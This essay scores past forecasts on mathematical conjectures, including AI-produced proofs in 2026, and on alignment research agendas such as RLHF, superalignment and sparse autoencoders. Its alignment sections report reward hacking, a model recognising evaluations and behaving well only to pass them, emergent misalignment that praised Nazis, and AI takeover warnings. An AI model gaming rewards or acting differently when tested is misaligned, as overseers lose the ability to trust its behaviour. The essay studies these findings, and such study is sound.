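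The wording of a problem can still cause disputes. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems, is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution that relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. Scientific American judged that this solved the problem as Clay had written it, but not as many experts had imagined it. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result without the force. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called their written proof readable but incomplete.

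### Hilbert's three predictions

David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century, is said to have ranked three open problems by how soon they would be solved, in a lecture around 1920. He hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis himself, because there had been so much recent progress on it. He thought the youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

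Hilbert predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved first, then Fermat's last theorem, and then the transcendence of 2^√2. The order turned out to be the reverse. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930, using ideas that Alexander Gelfond had published the year before. Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open. Hilbert was optimistic about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had made progress on it. That was a sensible reason, but progress on a problem does not show how much work remains.

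The evidence for the story is thin. It comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who attended the lecture as a student, and it appeared in Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert, half a century after the lecture. Hilbert did write in 1900 that he considered the transcendence proof "very difficult", which fits the story, but he did not say there that it was harder than the other two problems. People retell the story because the prediction failed badly, so it can't show how often mathematicians make such mistakes.

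### Three polls on P versus NP

Polls give a fairer sample. The computer scientist William Gasarch has run three on P versus NP, the question of whether problems with quickly checkable solutions are also quick to solve. For the first, Gasarch (2002), in *The P=?NP Poll*, collected answers from 100 people, mostly specialists. Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, compares all three polls. The median dates below are calculated from the published counts, treating "never" and "a long time" as later than any date:

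| Poll | Respondents | Believed P ≠ NP | Expected an answer by 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 62% | 2030s |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 53% | 2060s |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 66% | 2050s |

In the first poll, 17 people expected an answer by 2019, and all were wrong. They included some of the field's most distinguished members, such as Juris Hartmanis, a founder of complexity theory, who guessed 2012, and László Lovász and Neil Immerman, who both guessed 2017. Jeff Hirst recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that somebody would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure".

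As a group, however, the respondents were not especially optimistic. If conjectures fall at a constant yearly rate λ, as in Hisano and Sornette's model, the chance of a solution within t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

At their rate of about 1% a year, the model gives about a 16% chance of an answer within 18 years of the first poll, close to the 17% of respondents who expected one by then. The share of people who name a date is not quite a probability, but if the group had given a 17% chance, the lack of an answer would be only weak evidence against its forecast. But about a fifth of the 2019 respondents expected an answer by the end of 2029, twice the model's figure of 10%.

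The median predicted date moved about 20 years later between the first and last polls, which were 17 years apart. This shift may be reasonable, even though it resembles the habit of always putting human-level AI 30 years away. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a problem that has survived another decade has the same expected wait as before. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gave this as his reason in 2019: "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future." An average wait of 50 years corresponds to a rate of 2% a year, twice Hisano and Sornette's rate.

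Changes in the respondents' optimism are harder to justify. The share expecting an answer by 2100 rose from 53% in 2012 to 66% in 2019, which amazed Gasarch because he had seen little or no progress in those years.

Others doubted that predicting a date was meaningful. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, wrote that a proof would depend almost entirely on new knowledge, much as Deutsch argues about discoveries in general, so he was unsure whether it would take decades, centuries or millennia. Stephen Fenner thought nobody would ever solve the problem, but in 2002 he offered smaller bets over longer periods: $5,000 that it would stay open for five years, $1,000 for ten, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. He would have won the first three bets.

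Respondents agreed even less about the method. Of the 52 who answered the question about it in 2002, 16 expected a solution to come from new techniques, 11 from combinatorics or complexity theory, 10 from mathematics outside the field and 9 from logic, so at most a minority can turn out to be right about a specific method. One called higher cohomology, a tool from topology and algebra, "inevitable". By 2019, eight people seemed to favour geometric complexity theory, a research programme that applies algebraic geometry to such questions, down from 11 who named it in 2012.

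Andy Klapper gave a more useful test of tractability in 2002, which was whether anyone had a plan whose steps, if completed, would settle the problem. He pointed out that Wiles had such a plan for Fermat's last theorem and others had them for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had one for P versus NP. The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP both remain unsolved, and Klapper's test doesn't predict when a problem will be solved.

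### Believing a conjecture and proving it

A mathematician can be confident of an answer while having no idea how to prove it. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) argued that theorists should not stay agnostic about questions that may remain open for decades, because too much scepticism would slow them down. Much of the field works by proving what would follow if some conjecture were true.

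Two such conjectures concern satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a talk by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, defines the conjectures roughly as follows:

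- The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) says that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0, however small.
- The strong version (SETH) says that as the permitted number of variables per condition grows, no single δ < 1 allows a solution in about 2^(δn) steps every time.

Both would have consequences well beyond satisfiability. The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* mentions cryptography, data structures and whether some already fast algorithms can be improved.

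In 2018 Ryan Williams published probabilities for a list of unproved statements, which researchers rarely do. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, 70% to the Exponential Time Hypothesis and 25% to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow had compared people who believe P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive, and he thought Williams's remaining 20% for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high.

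In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of ETH with a machine-checked proof, which also refuted SETH. Williams's two forecasts averaged a Brier score of 0.28, slightly worse than answering 50% to both. But the two outcomes are linked, so they amount to little more than one test, and he was right to doubt SETH. A theorist who treated ETH as an established fact would have scored much worse.

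His 70% may even have been a fair judgement of the evidence. To refute ETH, somebody had to find one family of fast enough algorithms. To prove it, somebody would have had to rule out every possible algorithm, and the proof would also have shown that P ≠ NP. The refutation was therefore much easier to find if ETH was false than a proof was if it was true. Suppose a refutation was five times as likely to turn up in a given year. Someone with Williams's 70% who heard only that ETH had been settled should then have given a chance of

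(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 68%

that it was false.

In his 2019 poll, Gasarch tested whether theorists reason this way. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine that three experts woke them at 3 a.m., announced that somebody had settled the question, and left without giving the answer. Of the 89 who replied, 72 said they would keep their belief and 17 said they would switch to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched too, because a proof of P ≠ NP seemed so far away. Several of those who kept their view noted that the three experts themselves believed P ≠ NP, so the replies may reflect opinions about the experts as much as opinions about the problem.

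### The results of 2026

Together with ETH, three other results allow a comparison between the answers that experts expected and the ones that emerged:

| Problem | Open since | Expected answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | True | False |
| Exponential time hypothesis | About 2000 | True, with some doubt | False |
| VP versus VNP | Late 1970s | Different | Different |
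| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | True | True |

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and raised the prize to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, which means that anyone trying to prove it had been attempting something impossible.

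Another long-standing conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, was disproved in July. It says that if a map given by polynomials passes a simple test for being reversible near every point, another set of polynomials reverses it everywhere. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) covered mathematicians' reaction to the news that AI had settled it. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample, which works in three or more dimensions, is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

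In all three cases where a conjecture failed, one construction was enough to disprove it. This may be why 2026 produced so many surprising answers. If AI finds constructions sooner than general proofs, false conjectures will be overrepresented among the first to be settled. The 2026 results are therefore poor evidence that a similar share of the remaining conjectures is false.

VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP. The determinant and the permanent are both sums of products of the numbers in a square table, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The resulting cancellations make the determinant easy to compute, and no similar shortcut was known for the permanent. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the permanent can't be computed with only a modest number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson described the two proofs in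 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Fortnow called the result, "for now", the year's most important in computational complexity. Experts had correctly predicted the answer but were less prepared for the timing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Experts had also expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. The hypothesis is that the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. Those zeros determine how closely the primes follow their average spacing.

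The experts were wrong about when a proof would come. The journalist Kai Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and prediction markets also gave the Riemann hypothesis low odds. Alpöge himself had planned, as a student, to wait decades before attempting it.

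Nothing published three months earlier gave much warning. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of asking for the full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been a fair description of what people knew in August, but it was a poor guide to what would happen in November.

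Mathematicians have a mixed record of predicting which method will solve a problem. In February 2026, the survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* outlined a possible proof based on trace formulas, which relate the zeros of the zeta function to primes. The survey uses only the primes below 13 to approximate the first 50 zeros, with errors between about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵⁵, and proves that the approximate zeros lie exactly on the line where the hypothesis places the true ones. To complete the proof, mathematicians still had to show that the approximations converge to the true zeros as more primes are included. That route may still work, but a different one led to a proof first.

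Alpöge and Claude started from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The proof uses differentiation to count how many times a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method did not seem to carry over. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations from a different part of number theory.

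Tao had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His forecast fits what is known of the proof, which appeared to him on a first look to draw on much of modern number theory. But it would also have fitted many other proofs, and a researcher could not have used it to decide where to start.

### What forecasters expected AI to do

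In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecast of its 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication to do so. The superforecaster Dan Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

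A proof published in 2026 can't meet the 2027 deadline under this rule. The experts' 10% forecast will therefore get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. If the question had been whether AI would produce a correct solution by the deadline, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. Anyone who sees only the score will conclude that the experts were right to expect slow progress. It is also hard to tell from the forecasts what the experts believed about mathematics, because some lowered their estimates to account for the rule and others may not have known about it.

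Panellists who gave low probabilities often used base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate that implies about an 18% chance of another solution within five years. Mayland objected that the problems were then about a century old on average. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years implies only about a 4% chance of solving any of the remaining six within five years. The choice of starting date thus changes the estimate fourfold, and neither figure accounts for a new kind of solver.

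Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Mayland called this statement the biggest influence on his forecast. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was right about the problem and only a few months too early, but OpenAI published the solution. By contrast, the president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

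Forecasters on Metaculus have also considered whether AI or a human will solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whenever that happens. In November 2025, they gave AI a 38% chance (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*), so they thought a human would probably solve it.

### The problem or the solver

To forecast that a problem is out of reach, experts must judge both how hard it is and how capable its future solvers will be. Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that they misjudged the solvers. Many of LEAP's more doubtful panellists argued that AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for "deep conceptual breakthroughs", or that it would need a new architecture. They may have been right about how much originality the problems required but wrong about how soon AI could supply it.

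The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this explanation. Its Lean code is too long for people to have written by hand in a reasonable time, and nobody has a short version yet. Oliver Friedman, a 2019 respondent, predicted a similar proof for P versus NP. He expected a neural network to find it and people to be able to verify each step without any intuition for why the result is true.

Other results suggest that some problems were easier than experts had believed. The Jacobian counterexample is quick to check, and Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler refutations of ETH within days. Simplifying a known answer is easier than finding it, so this does not prove that people were close to solving these problems. But the solutions were within human understanding, and researchers may have looked elsewhere because they believed the conjectures.

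A possible human proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have helped distinguish between the two explanations. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026) released a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, in *Hurried Announcement*. Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had studied it for months, and it was "so far looking good". Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. If Masullo can repair it, the hypothesis was within reach of an unaided person too, and those who put it decades away had misjudged the problem's difficulty as well as the pace of AI.

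In December 2026, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem from quantum physics were still open. Some of LEAP's optimists had thought Navier–Stokes and Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer were suited to AI because computers could explore them numerically. They were right about Navier–Stokes, but the Riemann hypothesis was settled before Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer. In 2018, 26 people told Gasarch that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2029, a deadline that is still three years away. One respondent, Ryan Krusinga, expected an early answer because of artificial mathematicians. Another, Hal Gabow, expected one because too many smart people were working on the problem.

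## How have alignment researchers' bets on agendas turned out?

Alignment researchers' forecasts about their own agendas are harder to score than mathematicians' forecasts, which anyone can score once a proof exists. People disagree about what success would look like, and few alignment researchers have written down what they expected.

This section covers an agenda only if the people behind it published a dated statement of what they expected from it. This rule excludes most alignment research and probably favours confident researchers, since those with doubts have little reason to announce a target. The qualifying statements come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment since about 2003, from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Three of the statements concern interpretability,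 the attempt to understand a neural network by examining its internal workings.

| Agenda | Date of statement | What its holders expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's new foundations for AI | November 2018 | A new basis for AI that people could understand and align; no deadline | MIRI said in 2020 that it had "largely failed" |
| Training from human feedback | June 2017 | Learning from people's preferences would become as easy as learning from a programmed score; no deadline | Standard in chatbots, but one originator warns of an AI takeover |
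| OpenAI's superalignment team | July 2023 | Core technical problems solved by July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024; problems unsolved |
| Anthropic's sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | The next main obstacle to interpreting language models would be engineering, not science; no deadline | Anthropic no longer puts full explanation first |
| Anthropic's interpretability goal | April 2025 | Tools that reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 | Tools in use, but not reliable enough |
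| Amodei's longer bet on interpretability | April 2025 | Reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI by 2030–35 | Not yet due |
| Anthropic's automated red-teaming | February 2026 | A system that finds ways round its safeguards as well as outside testers do, by 1 January 2027 | Completed in October 2026 |

Only four of the seven statements had a deadline and none had a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

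### MIRI's mathematics

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, a branch of mathematics that describes how an ideal reasoner would think and choose. One problem it studied was that ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no real computer does. In 2016, MIRI researchers found a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, roughly by setting betting odds that no fast strategy could exploit for unlimited profit. This was a theoretical advance, but it has not yet led to a method for aligning an AI system.

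In a later history of its strategy, MIRI says that it moved its main effort to more "engineering-heavy" projects in 2017. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wanted practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, in the hope that people could follow such a system's reasoning from the start. MIRI kept most of this work secret.

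In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. The work stopped partly because he and Yudkowsky thought artificial general intelligence might arrive before it was finished. They had concluded that the method would not succeed in time, which is a weaker claim than that it could never succeed. Outsiders can't check either claim without seeing the research.

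The 2020 statement did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study. That year's public work included infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when possibly none of one's hypotheses is exactly true.

MIRI's leaders also remained as pessimistic as before about most other people's proposals. If their own project failed because alignment was harder than they had thought, that was a reason to doubt every agenda. But if they had misjudged their own approach, the failure was a reason to put less trust in their low opinion of the others.

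In January 2024, MIRI said it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its top priority, while continuing to support some technical research. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling a catastrophe on that scale "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced AI research. This forecast covers every alignment agenda, but it has no date and would not apply if governments suspended the research.

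### Training from human feedback

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to get round a practical obstacle, which is that programmers can't write a formula for most of what people want. In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

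1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

When a person compares two clips, they should choose one that scores a point higher about 73% of the time. The system then learns behaviour that earns high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

Christiano and his colleagues hoped in the long run to make learning from preferences no harder than learning from a programmed score, so that powerful systems could serve complex human values. They were largely right about the first part. By 2022 OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released that November, also used it.

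The second part is in doubt, partly because of a problem that appeared in the first experiments. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Christiano now worries about a version of the same problem. He thinks training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

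The warning is consistent with Christiano's original forecast. In a 2023 essay on the impact of this research, he wrote that he had expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of an AI's actions. He had seen the method as a basic step before working on harder problems. Critics replied that this step had done harm by making chatbots profitable, which sped up the development of more dangerous systems. The agenda's supporters were right that the problem could be solved and about how to solve it, but people still disagree about whether the solution helped.

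### OpenAI's four-year aim

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, check that it could be trusted, and then run it at a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to the time of the announcement.

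The company admitted that it might fail but said it was optimistic. It also set a standard for success, which is rare in alignment. The standard was evidence and arguments that would convince the machine-learning and safety communities that the problem was solved.

In its best-known experiment, the team studied how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves. It trained a large model on the often mistaken answers of a much smaller one, then measured how much of the gap the large model closed between the small model's score and the score it would get if trained on correct answers. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, a score of 75% after learning from the small model closes half the gap. The results were encouraging on ordinary language tasks but much weaker when the models had to predict which chatbot answer people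 would prefer, the task closest to real alignment training.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never gave it the promised fifth. Like the fusion planners' dates, the four-year aim depended on resources that did not arrive, so the team's end is poor evidence about whether the plan could have worked. But anyone relying on the aim also needed to know how long OpenAI would support it, and the team's leaders badly misjudged that.

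The deadline is July 2027. On 1 December 2026, Lifland wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that he and his colleagues did not think anyone was just a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Because well-informed people remain unconvinced, the problem is unsolved by OpenAI's own standard. If the same group is right that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, one part of the plan may still be roughly on time, but that will not show that people can trust such an AI to do alignment research.

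### How interpretability is supposed to work

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, with each number produced by one artificial neuron. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of the computation from those numbers, as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software. In 2021, Anthropic researchers wrote that this work might help to explain existing safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

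The work began with image models, where some neurons stood for a recognisable thing. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the example of a car detector that looked for wheels in the lower part of a car. But most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of words and ideas. Anthropic attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons.

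Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way if the concepts correspond to the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point 120 degrees apart. The first neuron reacts to all three concepts and the second to two of them, so neither neuron can be interpreted alone. But someone who knows the three directions can measure how far the activations point along each. If only one concept is present, the result is 1 for that concept and −0.5 for the other two.

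Researchers don't know the directions in a real model, so they try to find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. If x′ is the rebuilt version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second grows with the number and strength of active features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each feature then matches one concept that a person can name.

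Anthropic used SAEs to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. Anthropic also traced a few circuits, or chains of features. When somebody asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin.

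### The forecasts, and what happened to sparse autoencoders

When Anthropic published its first major sparse autoencoder (SAE) results in October 2023, it wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". This forecast implied that researchers had the right method and mostly needed to scale it up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also planned to scale SAEs to larger models, and an early progress update listed this as one of the team's two main goals, alongside basic research on SAEs.

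In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years. A company can set a goal that it has only a modest chance of meeting, so missing the 2027 target would not by itself make him a bad forecaster. The longer bet is a forecast, but nobody can count it as wrong until 2035.

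In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that they had tried using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the ones in the training examples. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are much simpler. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. The probes did better, and the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

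*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe being repeatedly fooled by encouraging results, until they tried hard to find a strong alternative and the advantage vanished. They added that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their result more convincing than the same result from a critic. Comparisons with weak alternatives may also explain why so many people had been optimistic about SAEs.

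Other researchers checked whether the features SAEs find are real, not just whether they are useful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built an artificial data set whose true features they knew, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, review evidence that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics found activity related to human emotions in brain scans of a dead salmon. If a method can produce a plausible explanation of a random network, then a convincing explanation of a trained one is weak evidence of progress, and researchers who based their forecasts on such explanations had weaker evidence than they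 thought.

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had completed its move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

### Was the premise wrong?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed in superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped introduce that idea, rejected the evidence for it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper revisits a circuit that he and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, which seemed to show the network storing the concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network recovers the concept from those neurons. He attributes most of the other confusing neurons to weak tools and design flaws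 in early networks.

A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that people could interpret about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of a newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. He admits that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity the researcher includes, and he calls his argument a working hypothesis.

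In reply, testingthewaters points out that interpretability was supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including behaviour in situations outside the training data. How clear a network looks depends on the data researchers use to examine it, so neurons that make sense on ordinary text may be harder to interpret in the cases that matter most for safety.

If Cammarata is right, interpretability researchers spent several years on a method for untangling networks that were not tangled. They would have been too pessimistic about whether people can understand neural networks and too optimistic about SAEs. If he is wrong, full explanation may be as hard as the SAE results suggest. Researchers still disagree about which is true, and the two possibilities call for opposite changes to the agenda.

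### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved away from trying to explain networks fully, which had proved difficult. The team now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing what models are thinking.

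Lindsey also gives demand for the work as a reason for the shift. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only their output may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer networks, and someone has to investigate why. A team could reasonably prioritize such work even if its long-term agenda were going well, so the shift is weaker evidence of failure than MIRI's 2020 statement.

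The most successful of the newer tools turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two copies of a model. The first copy writes a description of the activations, the second rebuilds the activations from that description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt version accurate. Training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. The tool's developers used it to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They confirmed these findings with other methods.

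Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), this tool compresses activations and reconstructs them, but the compressed form is sentences instead of a list of features. The 2023 forecast was right that autoencoders would matter, but its suggestion that the main task left was to scale up the existing kind was wrong.

Tools of this sort now support monitors that Anthropic runs on its models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The 2027 target has therefore not yet been met. Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and about thirteen months if it means the end. Amodei had described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

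### Benefits that nobody forecast

Defenders of these agendas reply that research often pays off in ways its authors did not predict. Their best example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. On the company's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team found a pattern of activations associated with noticing a test, and when they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. In a talk the day after announcing his team's change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named this case first among those that had influenced him.

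MIRI's defenders can point to the ideas and people that came out of it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, and colleagues introduced much of the vocabulary the field uses to discuss models that behave well only during training. Hubinger later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the 2026 work on turning activations into text. OpenAI's short-lived team developed a way of studying weak supervisors that other researchers have since used.

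A record that counted only original aims would miss these real benefits, but almost any large research programme produces something useful. If an agenda has ten possible side benefits, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Finding one afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the agenda was a good choice. Nobody knows what the same people would have produced with the same money on another agenda, which is what a fair comparison would require.

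It is also unclear how much credit ambitious interpretability deserves. Researchers can calculate a pattern like the one in the Sonnet audit by comparing activations on two sets of examples, without a full account of how the model works. But a team that had spent years studying model internals was probably quicker to see what had gone wrong and what to try.

### Forecasts of single results

Forecasts about a single experiment avoid some of these problems, because the result is known within months. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, for which they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis and recommended that AI enslave humanity, and it gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions about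 20% of the time. This did not happen when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class.

Betley's team had not been looking for what became one of the most discussed alignment findings of the year, and other researchers had not anticipated it either. Before publication, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

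The survey is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the result. But respondents rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, and the team already knew the finding was remarkable. If perfectly calibrated experts give each of 40 strange results a 5% chance, two will happen on average, and those two will become famous. Finding out whether alignment researchers are surprised too often would require collecting forecasts for a series of experiments, including the dull ones. Machine-learning researchers have begun to do this for their own field.

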